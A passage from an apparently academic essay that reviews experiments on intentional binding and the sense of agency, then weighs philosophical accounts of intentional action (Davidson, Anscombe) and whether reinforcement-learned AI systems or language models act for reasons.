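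*Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) describes a method of Buehner's that requires neither a clock nor an estimate in milliseconds. An interval starts when the participant presses a key, a separate machine presses a lever, or a visual signal appears. The participant then tries to press a key at the moment a visual stimulus is due. People pressed earlier when their own press or the machine's had started the interval than when the signal had, as if they expected a shorter delay after a cause.

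These results are good evidence that binding can occur without an intention. An intention may still strengthen it, since people's own presses had a stronger effect than the machine's. But someone who presses a button also sees their hand approach it and feels the contact, which could account for the difference.

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt. Wiesing and Zimmermann describe three kinds of trial. On active trials, participants pressed a virtual button. On fake-hand trials, they kept still and watched a fake hand press it, replaying a recording of their earlier movement. On no-hand trials, the button went down by itself. Participants then estimated the time between the press and a tone.

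Estimates were shorter on active trials than on no-hand trials, which is the usual binding effect. They were just as short on fake-hand trials, even though participants in a follow-up experiment reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that binding reflects how the brain combines information from several senses about a cause and its effect, and need not involve intention or agency.

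The equal estimates on active and fake-hand trials count against the intention explanation, but the experiment doesn't clearly favour causation over predictability. The button also produced the tone on no-hand trials, when estimates were longer. A visible hand may have made the button press look more like a cause, or it may just have warned participants that the press was coming.

### A replication with the opposite result

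Wiesing and Zimmermann ran three versions of the virtual-reality experiment, each with 26 people. The tone came 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds after the press, 467 on average. People's average estimates, in milliseconds, were:

| Version | Active | Fake hand | No hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delays in separate blocks, same hand recordings for everyone | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| 2. Delays in random order, same hand recordings for everyone | 315 | 351 | 346 |
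| 3. Delays in random order, participants' own hand recordings | 378 | 410 | 411 |

In all three versions, people gave the shortest estimates when they pressed the button themselves. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factors in favour of a difference between active and fake-hand trials were about 3,194, 9.5 and 4.1. The evidence for this difference was therefore weakest in the third version, which was closest to the original.

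Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that memory was hiding the difference in the original experiment. When delays come in random order, people's estimates tend to move towards the average of the delays they have recently experienced. This brings the estimates closer together, which can make a real difference between conditions harder to see. To reduce this tendency, they put each delay in its own block in the first version, but it didn't work. For each extra millisecond of real delay, estimates rose by 0.49 milliseconds in the first version and 0.57 in the second, and the difference was not significant. The gap between active and fake-hand trials appeared in both versions.

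They then considered the hand recordings. People may predict the moment of a press better when they watch their own movement, which could increase binding on fake-hand trials. But the difference remained in the third version, which used each participant's own recordings.

The most obvious remaining difference was the equipment. Suzuki and colleagues tracked hands with infrared cameras on the headset, while Wiesing and Zimmermann strapped controllers to participants' hands. The camera system can lag, and one study found it underestimated the duration of movements by up to 13%. Imprecise tracking would affect both conditions with a visible hand, which might explain why the original experiment found no difference between them. Wiesing and Zimmermann offer this explanation only tentatively, and nobody seems to have tested it by running the same experiment with both devices.

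They conclude that binding depends on intention rather than causation. The replication casts doubt on the claim that binding is equally strong without an action, but their conclusion goes further than the results. The button press produced the tone in every condition, so the experiments can't show that causation makes no difference. Participants also decided when to press on active trials but had to wait for the press on the others. Their shorter estimates could therefore reflect better predictions, or the movement itself, rather than intention.

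### Making the movements equally predictable

*No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem by comparing three events that were about equally predictable: a voluntary movement, a passive movement, and an external sensory event. Each event triggered a sound or a visual stimulus, depending on the experiment, and participants estimated the interval between the two.

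Participants' estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but both kinds of movement led to shorter estimates than the external event did. Kong and colleagues conclude that binding comes from combining sensory information and predicting when events will occur, not from intention.

This is stronger evidence against a role for intention than the machine experiment, because people moved in both crucial conditions. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, cite a similar 2019 result from Kirsch and colleagues, who found no difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary actions once they controlled for predictability.

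Other studies do find more binding when people move voluntarily. In a 2017 experiment by Borhani and colleagues, which Hoerl and colleagues discuss, binding occurred when an experimenter pressed down the participant's finger, but it was stronger when participants pressed the key themselves. The 2025 meta-analysis of clock studies likewise found larger shifts for more voluntary actions. But people can usually predict their own movements better than those that someone else imposes, so these results don't by themselves show that intention matters. A few experiments that control for predictability are more informative here than many that don't. Even when controlled experiments find no difference, though, they could have missed a small effect of intention.

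*The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions*, an undated draft by Pech, Berry and Cleeremans, reports an experiment that varied both choice and predictability. Participants saw a grid of nine words and either chose one freely, selected one as instructed, or watched the computer select one. A picture and a tone then followed. Depending on the condition, the picture matched the selected word every time, a third of the time or a ninth of the time. Participants rated their sense of agency on half the trials and estimated the delay before the tone on the rest.

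The draft's main conclusion, stated in its title, is that reports of agency depend on what people choose, while binding depends on what they predict. A recording fault left at most 36 of the 51 participants with usable timing data. The experiment also varied only how well people could predict which picture would appear, and not how well they could predict when the tone would sound. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which being able to predict the exact tone did not increase binding, so the evidence that predicting what will occur increases binding is mixed.

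### The same press with less sense of control

Kong and colleagues varied whether the movement was voluntary. Gutzeit and colleagues instead had people press a key voluntarily every time and varied whether the press seemed to have an effect.

They first checked that their method produced ordinary binding. Forty people saw four small pictures around the centre of a screen. On agency trials, participants pressed an arrow key and one of the pictures turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. On baseline trials, they pressed nothing, and a picture appeared, then turned yellow after one of the same delays. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as the interval had seemed to last. On average, they released it 149 milliseconds too early on agency trials and 79 milliseconds too early on baseline trials, so the interval seemed shorter when they had acted.

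In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key on baseline trials too. The key corresponded to a picture that had been changing colour at random since the start of the trial. Their press triggered one last change, but it looked like part of the random series. Participants rated their responsibility for the change at 26% on baseline trials and 79% on agency trials. Yet their reproductions of the interval were short by similar amounts, 143 milliseconds on baseline trials and 131 on agency trials.

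In an unplanned analysis, Gutzeit and colleagues found that the results were about seven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was a typical binding effect. They also looked separately at ten participants with an especially large gap in their ratings (5% against 90%). These participants showed no significant difference in their reproductions either, but such a small group provides only weak evidence.

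This experiment is a problem for both the intention and the causation explanations. Participants felt much less responsible for the colour change on baseline trials, and presumably had a weaker impression of having caused it, yet the interval seemed just as short. However, they intended to press the key in both conditions, so the result is compatible with the view that binding depends on voluntary movement and not on the sense of having produced the effect. Kong and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to that view.

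Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people group a press and a colour change together simply because both belong to the same trial. Alternatively, a voluntary press may attract attention in a way that changes how long the next interval seems. The two conditions in the second experiment produced similar errors, which were larger than those of people who only watched in the first experiment. But the second experiment had no condition without a press for comparison, so it doesn't directly show that either condition produced binding.

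### How the clock could create binding

Most of these challenges come from experiments in which people judge intervals. The clock method has its own problems, which Han and colleagues set out in their review. They point out that a reported time depends on when the event occurred, how long the person took to become aware of it, and any bias in locating the moving clock hand. For a tone, the measured shift is therefore:

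shift = (L₁ − L₀) + (B₁ − B₀)

Here L is the delay before the person becomes aware of the tone and B is the bias. The subscript 1 refers to tones that follow a press and 0 to tones on their own. If the press changes the bias by −30 milliseconds, the tone will seem to shift 30 milliseconds earlier even if the person hears it no sooner.

A press could do this in several ways. Han and colleagues note that participants in one study made fewer eye movements towards the clock hand while waiting for a tone they had produced than while waiting for one that came by itself. People also often remember a moving object as further along its path than it was. This error can create binding only if its size varies, which may happen when people look at the clock differently.

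Attention is probably the best-supported of these explanations. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Schwarz and Weller briefly changed the colour of the clock hand. The change was irrelevant to the task, but the times participants reported shifted towards it. When it came before the key press or after the tone, the usual binding effect reversed. An event that participants neither intended nor believed to be a cause could therefore produce shifts like those researchers attribute to agency.

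Binding shifts are often only a few tens of milliseconds, and errors in clock readings are large enough that a small change in bias could produce a shift of that size. In one study that Han and colleagues cite, people's average errors in timing a sound ranged from 40 milliseconds too early to 33 too late, and reports by the same person typically had a standard deviation of about 111 milliseconds. Across studies, the average error for a group has ranged from 166 milliseconds too early to 95 too late.

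However, the clock's spatial errors can't explain all binding. In four experiments, Muth and colleagues replaced the clock with a sequence of spoken letters, which participants used to report when events had occurred. According to Han and colleagues, binding appeared in most of these experiments. Attention might still explain these results.

Asking people to judge intervals avoids the clock's moving hand, but other problems remain. In the online experiment by Silver and colleagues, wherever acting and watching differed within a method, people judged the interval to be longer when they acted, which is the opposite of binding. Silver and colleagues attribute this partly to their comparison, because the button press that participants watched was instantaneous, while their own press took time and they may have counted from when they decided to move. Han and colleagues point out that a key press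 usually lasts more than 200 milliseconds, and most clock studies don't tell people which part of it to time. Any experiment that compares pressing with watching could have a similar problem.

### Whether binding agrees with other measures

Dewey and Knoblich tested 78 people to see whether those who felt more control also showed more binding. Participants pressed a key and reproduced the delay before a tone, then reproduced the delay between two tones that a computer played. Each person's binding score was the difference between the two reproduced delays. Participants also rated their confidence that they had caused the tones, and a separate task measured sensory attenuation.

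| Delay before the tone | Correlation of binding with ratings in the same task | Correlation of binding with sensory attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 400 ms | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 1,200 ms | 0.13 | 0.25 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant. Noise in the binding scores probably does not fully explain this, because people's scores at different delays correlated with one another (0.41 to 0.72). But the ratings may have been uninformative. Participants could easily tell that their presses produced the tones, so differences in their answers may have reflected how they used the scale. Sensory attenuation was also unreliable, appearing only in people who had done the binding task first.

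The study can't rule out a moderate relation either. With 78 people, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.38. But even at 0.38, binding would account for only about 14% of the variation in ratings, which is too little for researchers to use either measure as a substitute for the other.

Hoerl and colleagues list other studies that found correlations between binding and explicit judgements of agency, and several more that didn't. Binding and agency ratings might also both increase when an experimenter gives people more control, even if the people who show the most binding don't give the highest ratings.

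In a 2011 experiment by Obhi and Hall, described by Dewey and Knoblich, one participant started a movement and a second participant's body moved passively along with it. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported a sense of agency. If binding measured agency directly, the second participant's binding would be a false positive.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, examined individual results from a pilot study and a public dataset. Both showed the expected effects on average, but 15 of the 35 people in the pilot study and 11 of the 20 in the public dataset had an average shift in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome.

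We should expect many reversals if the average effect is modest, so these numbers are less damaging than they sound. Suppose shifts follow a bell curve across people, and the average shift is half a standard deviation. About 31% of people will then have a reversed shift for the action, and 31% for the outcome. If the two shifts are unrelated, about 52% will have at least one reversal. Some of those reversals will come from noise, since each person's average is uncertain. Someone with one reversed shift can also show binding overall if the other shift is larger.

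The reversals therefore don't show that binding is an artefact, but they do make it hard to use binding to learn about one person. If a patient perceived a tone as later when it followed a key press, a clinician could not infer that the patient lacked a sense of agency, because many healthy people would show the same result.

### What a defender of binding could say

One defence of binding as a measure of agency is that it has two sources, a belief that one event caused another and a separate contribution from agency. This would explain why a machine's press can produce some binding and a person's own press can produce more. To measure agency, researchers would test whether voluntary actions produce more binding than other causes that are equally convincing and predictable. Suzuki and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence. Wiesing and Zimmermann's results could be an example, if better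 prediction doesn't explain them. However, Kong and colleagues found no extra binding for voluntary movements.

Hoerl and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, in which binding comes only from the belief that one event caused the other. Intention can still increase binding, but only by making people more confident in that belief. If an experimenter presses down someone's finger and a tone follows, the experimenter might have caused both the press and the tone. Someone who presses the key herself can more easily rule this out. The same reasoning may apply to the 2002 experiment, because participants had little reason to think that a twitch could cause a tone.

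People also distinguish the main cause of an event from its background conditions. Hoerl and colleagues use this distinction to explain a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues. Participants changed a virtual aircraft's course with different amounts of help from an autopilot, but always pressed the final button themselves. Binding was stronger when they had made more of the decisions. Hoerl and colleagues suggest that when the autopilot had chosen the course, participants saw their press less as the cause of the change and more as something that allowed the autopilot to make it.

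This account explains a wide range of results without assuming a special feeling of agency, but it doesn't easily explain the two experiments that control most carefully for other differences. If voluntary movement makes people more confident about causes, Kong and colleagues should probably have found more binding for voluntary movements than for passive ones. Gutzeit and colleagues should have found less binding when the colour change seemed unrelated to the press. Hoerl and colleagues allow that binding may reflect an intuitive causal belief that differs from what people say. That could reconcile their account with the ratings in Gutzeit's experiment, but it also makes the account hard to test unless researchers can measure the intuitive belief in some other way. Hoerl and colleagues acknowledge that binding studies don't usually ask participants about causation.

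One can also accept that binding measures causal belief and still defend its use. Dewey and Knoblich define the sense of agency as the feeling of causing something to happen. If that definition is right, a measure that responds to apparent causation at least measures something relevant.

But to feel that I caused a tone, I must believe that a key press caused it and, as Hoerl and colleagues point out, that I pressed the key. Binding could at most be evidence of the first belief, which someone could also have about a machine's press. If a researcher already knows that the woman in the earlier example pressed the key voluntarily, binding might show how closely she connects her press with the tone. But binding is unlikely to reveal whether she or a machine moved her finger.

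## Why feeling in control and acting intentionally come apart

Even if binding did reveal whether the woman at the key felt that she had pressed it, it would not follow that she had pressed it on purpose. Getting from a number to an intention takes two inferences for a person and a third for a machine:

1. From the measurement to an experience. A shortened interval would have to show that she felt in control. Researchers would need evidence that the measure changes when the feeling changes, and not when only something else does, such as how predictable the tone is.
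2. From the experience to intentional action. Her feeling of control would have to show that she acted on purpose. Researchers would need cases in which they know independently whether people acted intentionally, so that they can count how often the feeling is wrong.
3. From people to machines. Researchers developed these measures on humans. To use one on a machine, they would need evidence that whatever produces the number in the machine resembles what produces it in people.

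Haggard's encyclopedia entry *Sense of Agency* (2026) points out that people can feel that they did something they didn't do, or do something and not feel responsible for it.

Such errors matter more when intentional action is rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that people feel in control of 95% of the movements they make on purpose and 20% of their other movements. If 90% of their movements are on purpose, a movement that feels controlled has about a 98% chance of being intentional. If an experimenter arranges for only 10% to be on purpose, the chance drops to about 35%, even though the 95% and 20% rates haven't changed. Laboratory illusions therefore don't show that people are usually wrong about their own actions. For machines, there is no agreed starting percentage, because people disagree about whether machines ever act intentionally.

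### Which sense of agency an experiment reaches

Grünbaum and Christensen blame much of the trouble with the first inference on the phrase "sense of agency". Each of the four constructs, or things, that they think it names needs a different kind of experiment:

| Construct | What the experimenter changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to recognise one's own movements | The movement | A device sometimes moves a participant's finger, and the participant says whether it did |
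| Felt quality of moving | The movement, or brain activity linked to it | Patients describe an urge to move while a surgeon stimulates their brain |
| Ability to recognise one's own effects | The effect | Participants learn which finger produces a red or blue square, then say whether they produced a square that a computer controlled |
| Felt quality of controlling effects | The effect | Participants wear a sensor glove and rate their control over a simulated hand that follows theirs more or less closely |

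In most experiments, the participant presses a key voluntarily on every trial, and only the tone or picture that follows varies. A low rating of control may show that she doubts she caused the tone, but the experiment can't show how pressing the key differs from having her finger pushed. Finding out whether she pressed it intentionally would require studying the press itself.

Grünbaum and Christensen also doubt that ratings measure the feeling of control itself. When people rate how heavy an object feels, a researcher can compare their answers with its actual weight. A feeling of control has no corresponding physical quantity, so nobody can tell participants what a rating of 60 should feel like, or whether they are using the scale correctly. Participants may answer an easier question instead.

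This may have happened in the experiment by Wenke, Fleming and Haggard in which unnoticed arrows made a key press easier to choose. Average ratings of control were about 50 out of 100 when the arrow matched the press and about 48 when it didn't. A rating near 50 might just mean "I don't know". When asked, participants said they had based their ratings on how often the colours appeared, and nobody mentioned how easy the choice had been. Grünbaum and Christensen add that an easier choice may simply feel nicer, and that people may have been rating that feeling.

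They advise studying the abilities instead, where answers can be wrong. This would make experiments easier to interpret, but it would avoid the first inference rather than support it, since a high score doesn't require any experience of control. Whether answers can be wrong also doesn't determine what an experiment measures. Yon's participants gave answers that were right or wrong, but they may well have relied on a feeling to give them.

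The distinctions are sound, but the evidence that the four constructs vary separately in people is weaker. It rests largely on missing correlations, and a task that reliably shows an average difference between conditions can still be bad at ranking people, as Grünbaum and Christensen note. In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, the same manipulations affected ratings and binding in the same way, yet the two never correlated significantly. (Some other changes to the procedure did affect them differently.)

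A correlation could be misleading too. Imaizumi and Tanno reported that ratings and binding were related from trial to trial, but Grünbaum and Christensen suspect that the correlation came from pooling trials with different delays. If a longer delay lowers both measures, they will correlate in the pooled data even if they are unrelated at each delay. Researchers could avoid this problem by checking each delay separately.

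### Corrections that people don't notice

People can control a movement well while knowing little about it. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) asked people to trace lines straight ahead of them on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer turned the line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. Participants consistently steered their hand the other way, so that the line looked straight. Correcting a 10-degree turn over a 20-centimetre line would take the hand about 3.5 centimetres off course.

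After each trial, participants said in which direction they thought their hand had moved. They grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 even got the direction wrong. In a second session, they closed their eyes and drew a line to show where their hand had gone. The drawings were also inaccurate, which ruled out the possibility that participants knew but couldn't put it into words. Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that healthy people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate.

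Later experiments found similar corrections in other settings. In *Altered visual feedback from an embodied avatar unconsciously influences movement amplitude*, people adjusted their arm movements to altered images of a virtual arm, and only three of 27 suspected any alteration. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, people walking in virtual reality did not reliably notice that their displayed path was wrong until it deviated by about 15 degrees on average.

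Participants in the 1998 experiment made these corrections because they intended to draw a straight line, and they succeeded, at least on the screen. They did not intend to move their hand to the left, even though they did so skilfully to keep the line straight. They would therefore give different answers about the same movement if asked about the line and then about the hand, and their feeling of control over the line would not show how much they knew about what their hand was doing.

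People may also know more than a yes-or-no answer reveals. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. The computer bent the cursor's path on 79% of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. Participants said whether it had done so and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They reported a deviation on 67% of the trials that had one and on 17% of the trials that didn't. They corrected their course whether or not they reported the deviation.

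Participants' confidence averaged 3.69 when they wrongly said there had been no deviation and 4.63 when they said so correctly. Their confidence also fell as the cursor strayed further from the straight path, even on trials where they missed the deviation. Pereira and colleagues conclude that people monitor their movements better than the 1998 experiment suggested.

Participants may have seemed unaware partly because they were cautious. Their response criterion (c) was 0.33, which means they tended to say "no" when unsure. But lower confidence could come from seeing the cursor wobble, and people can suspect that something went wrong without knowing which way their hand went. The deviations were also about twice as large as the largest in the 1998 study. The results cast doubt on the claim that people have no access to such errors, but they don't show that people are aware of each correction.

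People can also be wrong about whether they did what they meant to do. In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, participants were told to draw straight lines while they watched a virtual body draw ellipses. Their own movements bulged into ellipses too, but afterwards they said informally that they had drawn straight lines. They seem to have reported what they intended rather than what they did.

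### Actions that feel wrong and movements that feel right

Brain stimulation can produce a false feeling of agency. According to Bonicalzi and Haggard, stimulating the supplementary motor areas, which help to prepare movements, can give patients an urge to move without any movement. It can also produce movements that patients identify as their own. When stimulating the primary motor cortex produces a movement, they may instead feel that somebody else imposed it. The electrode causes the movement in both cases, so the difference in feeling doesn't come from a difference in who started it.

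The opposite error matters more for responsibility. In research that Haggard's entry cites, people showed less binding when somebody coerced them. Yet a person who gives in to a threat still intentionally does what the other person demands, and may choose carefully how to do it. Whether she is to blame is a separate question. Haggard also points out that a court may find a defendant guilty even if the defendant does not feel responsible for what happened.

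In anarchic hand, by contrast, the patient seems to have actually lost control. A weak sense of agency can therefore accompany either a movement nobody intended or an action someone performed intentionally but unwillingly.

### Free choices that somebody else arranged

A magician invites a spectator to take any card, but has made it very likely that she will take the queen of hearts. Magicians call this forcing. In *Forced Yet Free*, Toida (2026) argues that forcing raises the question of why a choice seems to be one's own, which binding cannot answer. The paper is theoretical and relies on earlier work by Pailhès, Kuhn and others, who used several forcing techniques and found that spectators could still feel that they had chosen freely.

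Toida distinguishes agency over a decision, an action and an outcome. Someone who picks up an object because an experimenter told her to controls her hand but has little agency over the decision. If she chooses an object in virtual reality and software corrects the path of her virtual hand, she makes the decision but has less agency over the action. Binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome, so it can't directly show who made the decision. The evidence on whether choice affects binding is mixed. In one experiment, people with more options showed more binding, while in another, having a choice raised or lowered ratings of agency without changing binding.

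Toida calls the link between a choice and the person who seems to have made it "authorship binding". Despite the name, this is unrelated to perceived time. Toida offers no new way to measure the link, which still needs to be explained.

The spectator takes the queen on purpose even if the magician influences which card she prefers. She is mistaken only if she thinks that nothing outside her influenced the choice. Toida points out that the order and layout of options affect ordinary choices too, so if outside influence were enough to remove agency, people would hardly ever have any. "I decided", "I could have chosen another card" and "nobody guided me" are separate claims, and a single rating of freedom could reflect any of them.

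In other tricks, the magician doesn't influence the spectator's choice but makes sure it has no effect on the outcome. He might ask her to touch one of two cards. If she touches the queen, he gives it to her, and if she touches the other card, he takes that one away and leaves her the queen. She touches a card intentionally, but if she thinks this determined which card she got, she is making a mistake like that of the woman with the dead key.

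Forcing shows that people can feel free while someone else steers their choices, but they may still be acting intentionally. A test of intentional action that required freedom from all steering would exclude most human choices.

### Telling a computer what to do

When someone instructs a computer, the computer's response comes between their action and the final result. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested how this affects binding and people's judgements of causing the result. They adapted an experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person (the leader) pressed a key to tell another (the follower) to press a key. Pfister and colleagues found binding between the leader's press and the follower's action, but neither person showed binding for the effect of the follower's action.

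In the first of their two online studies, they analysed answers from 35 people. A key press produced a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. On each trial, participants estimated one of the three intervals by choosing from a list of durations between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds.

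The second study, with 47 people in the analysis, turned the task into a game. A ghost moved left or right to gain or lose ten points, and Didion and colleagues removed the beep, so that the voice responded directly to the key press. After every 18 trials, participants also rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the ghost to move. The timing results were:

| Study | Interval | How people judged it | p |
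|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key press to beep | Shorter | below 0.001 |
| 1 | Beep to computer's voice | No reliable difference | 0.333 |
| 1 | Computer's voice to square moving | Longer | 0.005 |
| 2 | Key press to computer's voice | Shorter, by 41.9 ms | 0.006 |
| 2 | Computer's voice to ghost moving | No reliable difference (30.6 ms longer) | 0.059 |

Choosing the direction made no detectable difference to the timing estimates in either study, but it clearly affected the ratings in the second. Participants mostly judged that they had caused the ghost's movement when they had chosen its direction, and that they hadn't when the computer chose, even if they gained points.

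Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's action but not over the final outcome, although they could judge that they had caused the outcome. The ratings support the claim about judgement, but only for the effect of a specific command. They don't show that the outcome also had to be meaningful, because the researchers didn't collect such ratings in the first study, where the outcome meant little.

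The timing results are harder to interpret. In both studies, the shortened interval was the one between the participant's key press and the next sound. When that sound was a beep, the interval before the computer's voice showed no binding. So the voice in the second study may have functioned like the tone in an ordinary binding experiment, and people need not have experienced it as an action the computer took for them.

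The way Didion and colleagues calculated the errors adds to the difficulty. People tend to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones, so they corrected for this with a regression, a line that predicts the error from the interval's length, and analysed how far each answer lay from that line. In a standard regression, these distances average about zero over all the answers used to fit the line, so if the answers for one interval fall below it, others must lie above it. The results are therefore good evidence that people judged the first interval as shorter relative to the last, but weaker evidence that one interval shrank in absolute terms and the other didn't. Didion and colleagues do report that the uncorrected errors in the first study showed a similar pattern.

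The intervals also differed in how they began, one with a key press and another with a spoken word, and there was no condition in which people only watched. Even without these problems, the reliability of interval estimates as a measure of the sense of agency remains unclear, as *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* notes.

In this case, people's considered judgements seem a better guide to what they controlled than their timing estimates. They controlled the ghost's direction only when they chose it, and their ratings reflected this. Even in the general condition, the ghost would not have moved without their key press, so they must have taken the question to be about where it went rather than whether it moved. Didion and colleagues suggest designing systems that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility for what a computer does on their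 instructions.

Giving a computer more of the work can weaken a person's sense of agency, even when the computer helps. Didion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Coyle and colleagues, in which people kept their sense of agency with a little computer assistance but lost some of it with a lot. Wen and colleagues suggest that the sense of agency in assisted driving may depend most on whether the car does what the driver intends, because its exact movements will rarely match the driver's predictions.

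### Whose agency a machine's key press measures

People can show binding for actions they only watch. In Buehner's experiment, they showed it when a machine pressed the button. According to a meta-analysis cited in Haggard's entry, they also show it when they watch another person act, though less than for their own voluntary movements. Obhi and Hall found binding when two people acted together, but not when a person's partner was a computer. Those participants still judged that they had caused the outcome if the experimenters told them so.

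All of these timing judgements come from the human observer. Suppose a robot presses a key, a tone follows, and the person watching perceives the interval as shorter than it was. She may see the press as the cause of the tone, she may have been able to predict when the tone would come, or she may even think of the robot as an agent. Her judgement can't show what goes on inside the robot, because she would presumably give the same answer if the robot were replaying a recording and she didn't know. Buehner's results therefore aren't evidence that the machine had a sense of agency.

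To study the robot itself, researchers would need timing estimates from it, but these could be easy to produce. If programmed with the Bayesian model of binding, the robot would report shorter intervals whenever its signals were further apart than it expected and it assumed that its own press had caused the tone. It would do the same for somebody else's press if it made the same causal assumption.

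In humans, researchers can at least compare binding with what people say they felt and with cases where they clearly did or didn't intend to move, though the measures often disagree. The robot's shortened intervals would be evidence that it uses a certain kind of causal inference, which the programmer already knows. They would be evidence of a feeling of control only if there were independent reasons to think this inference produces such a feeling in people or robots. Even a robot that felt in control could be wrong, as people sometimes are, about whether it had acted on purpose.

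## Acting for reasons, acting on plans, and being interpretable as an agent

If a feeling of control doesn't make the woman's key press intentional, something else must. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and four of them often come up in discussions of AI:

| Philosopher | What matters about her key press | Does it require an experience of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Davidson | She wants the tone and believes that pressing will produce it, and this causes the press in the right way | No |
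| Elizabeth Anscombe | She can be asked for her reason, and she knows that she is pressing without having to observe it | No, but it requires a special kind of knowledge |
| Michael Bratman | She is committed to pressing, and the commitment guides what else she considers and does | No |
| Daniel Dennett | Ascribing beliefs and desires to her predicts what she does well enough | No |

Davidson and Anscombe both explain intentional action. Bratman mainly explains what an intention is, and Dennett explains what it takes to have beliefs and desires, so their accounts bear on intentional action less directly.

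### Davidson: reasons that cause the action

Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that to act for a reason, an agent must have a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that together rationalise the action and cause it. To rationalise an action is to show what the agent saw in it.

The causal condition is needed because people often have reasons they don't act on. Suppose the woman would like to hear the tone, and the experimenter also pays her for each press. Either reason would rationalise the press, but if she presses only for the money, her wish to hear the tone isn't why she pressed. Davidson argued that the difference lies in which reason caused the action. Frankish (2024) applies a similar standard to conversation in *What are large language models doing*. People ask a question because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know it.

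The main difficulty is the deviant causal chain, in which a belief and a desire cause the behaviour they rationalise, but in the wrong way. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire rationalise and cause the loosening, but he doesn't let go intentionally. The case of Bill, whose nerves made him shoot Joe by accident, has the same structure.

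A causal chain can also go wrong after the agent's movement. Davidson discussed a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which tramples the victim to death. One can exclude this case by requiring that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. That requirement doesn't help with the climber, because he never formed a plan.

A common reply, which John Bishop developed in *Natural Agency* (1989), is that the reasons must keep guiding the movement, not just start it. A climber who let go on purpose would have opened his fingers further if the rope had snagged, and might have stopped if the other man had found a foothold, whereas a nervous tremor would have continued in either case. A comparator could provide some of this guidance without producing any feeling of control. The reply is plausible, but it leaves open how much guidance is enough,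 since a quick, practised movement may be over before anyone could adjust it. Davidson doubted that anybody could fully specify the right way for reasons to cause an action.

Patrick Butlin has made the best-known case that some AI systems meet conditions of this kind. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning. Supervised learning compares each output with a correct answer, whereas reinforcement learning lets the system try things out and strengthens whatever leads to reward. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which meets the criteria for agency that the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output makes possible later.

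An invented example shows the difference. A robot can pick up a coin, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, or a key, which earns nothing but opens a box worth 10 on the next step. Engineers usually discount later rewards, say by a factor of 0.9 per step. The value of each choice is then:

coin: 1

key: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Reinforcement learning will therefore come to favour the key because of its consequences, while supervised learning will favour it only if somebody has labelled it correct.

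A robot could learn this by trial and error without representing the box. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, says that systems that learn this way satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, but reserves "action for reasons" for systems that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible futures. One example is a chess program that works out where each move leads, evaluates the resulting positions and moves accordingly. In Davidson's terms, its estimate of where a move leads and the value it assigns to the resulting position play something like the roles of belief and desire, and together they cause the move. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and makes the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions the essential property of agency.

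The implications for language models are less clear. Next-token prediction resembles supervised learning, because training scores each prediction against the token that came next in the text. A model with only this training would fail Butlin's 2022 test, even if its text sounded purposeful. But developers now also use reinforcement learning in post-training, sometimes on long tasks in which an early web search or software test helps the model succeed many steps later. A model trained this way is a much better candidate for minimal agency.

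Whether an AI system acts for reasons depends on what happens inside it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions that several philosophical theories set for representing the world. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act on goals. So the case for something like belief is currently stronger than the case for something like desire, and Davidson's account of acting for reasons requires both.

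### Anscombe: knowing what one is doing, and why

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason rather than a mere cause. "To hear the tone" answers this question. So does "for no particular reason", because the question still applies when the agent had no particular reason. But if the woman replies "I didn't know I was pressing it", she rejects the question, and the press wasn't intentional under that description.

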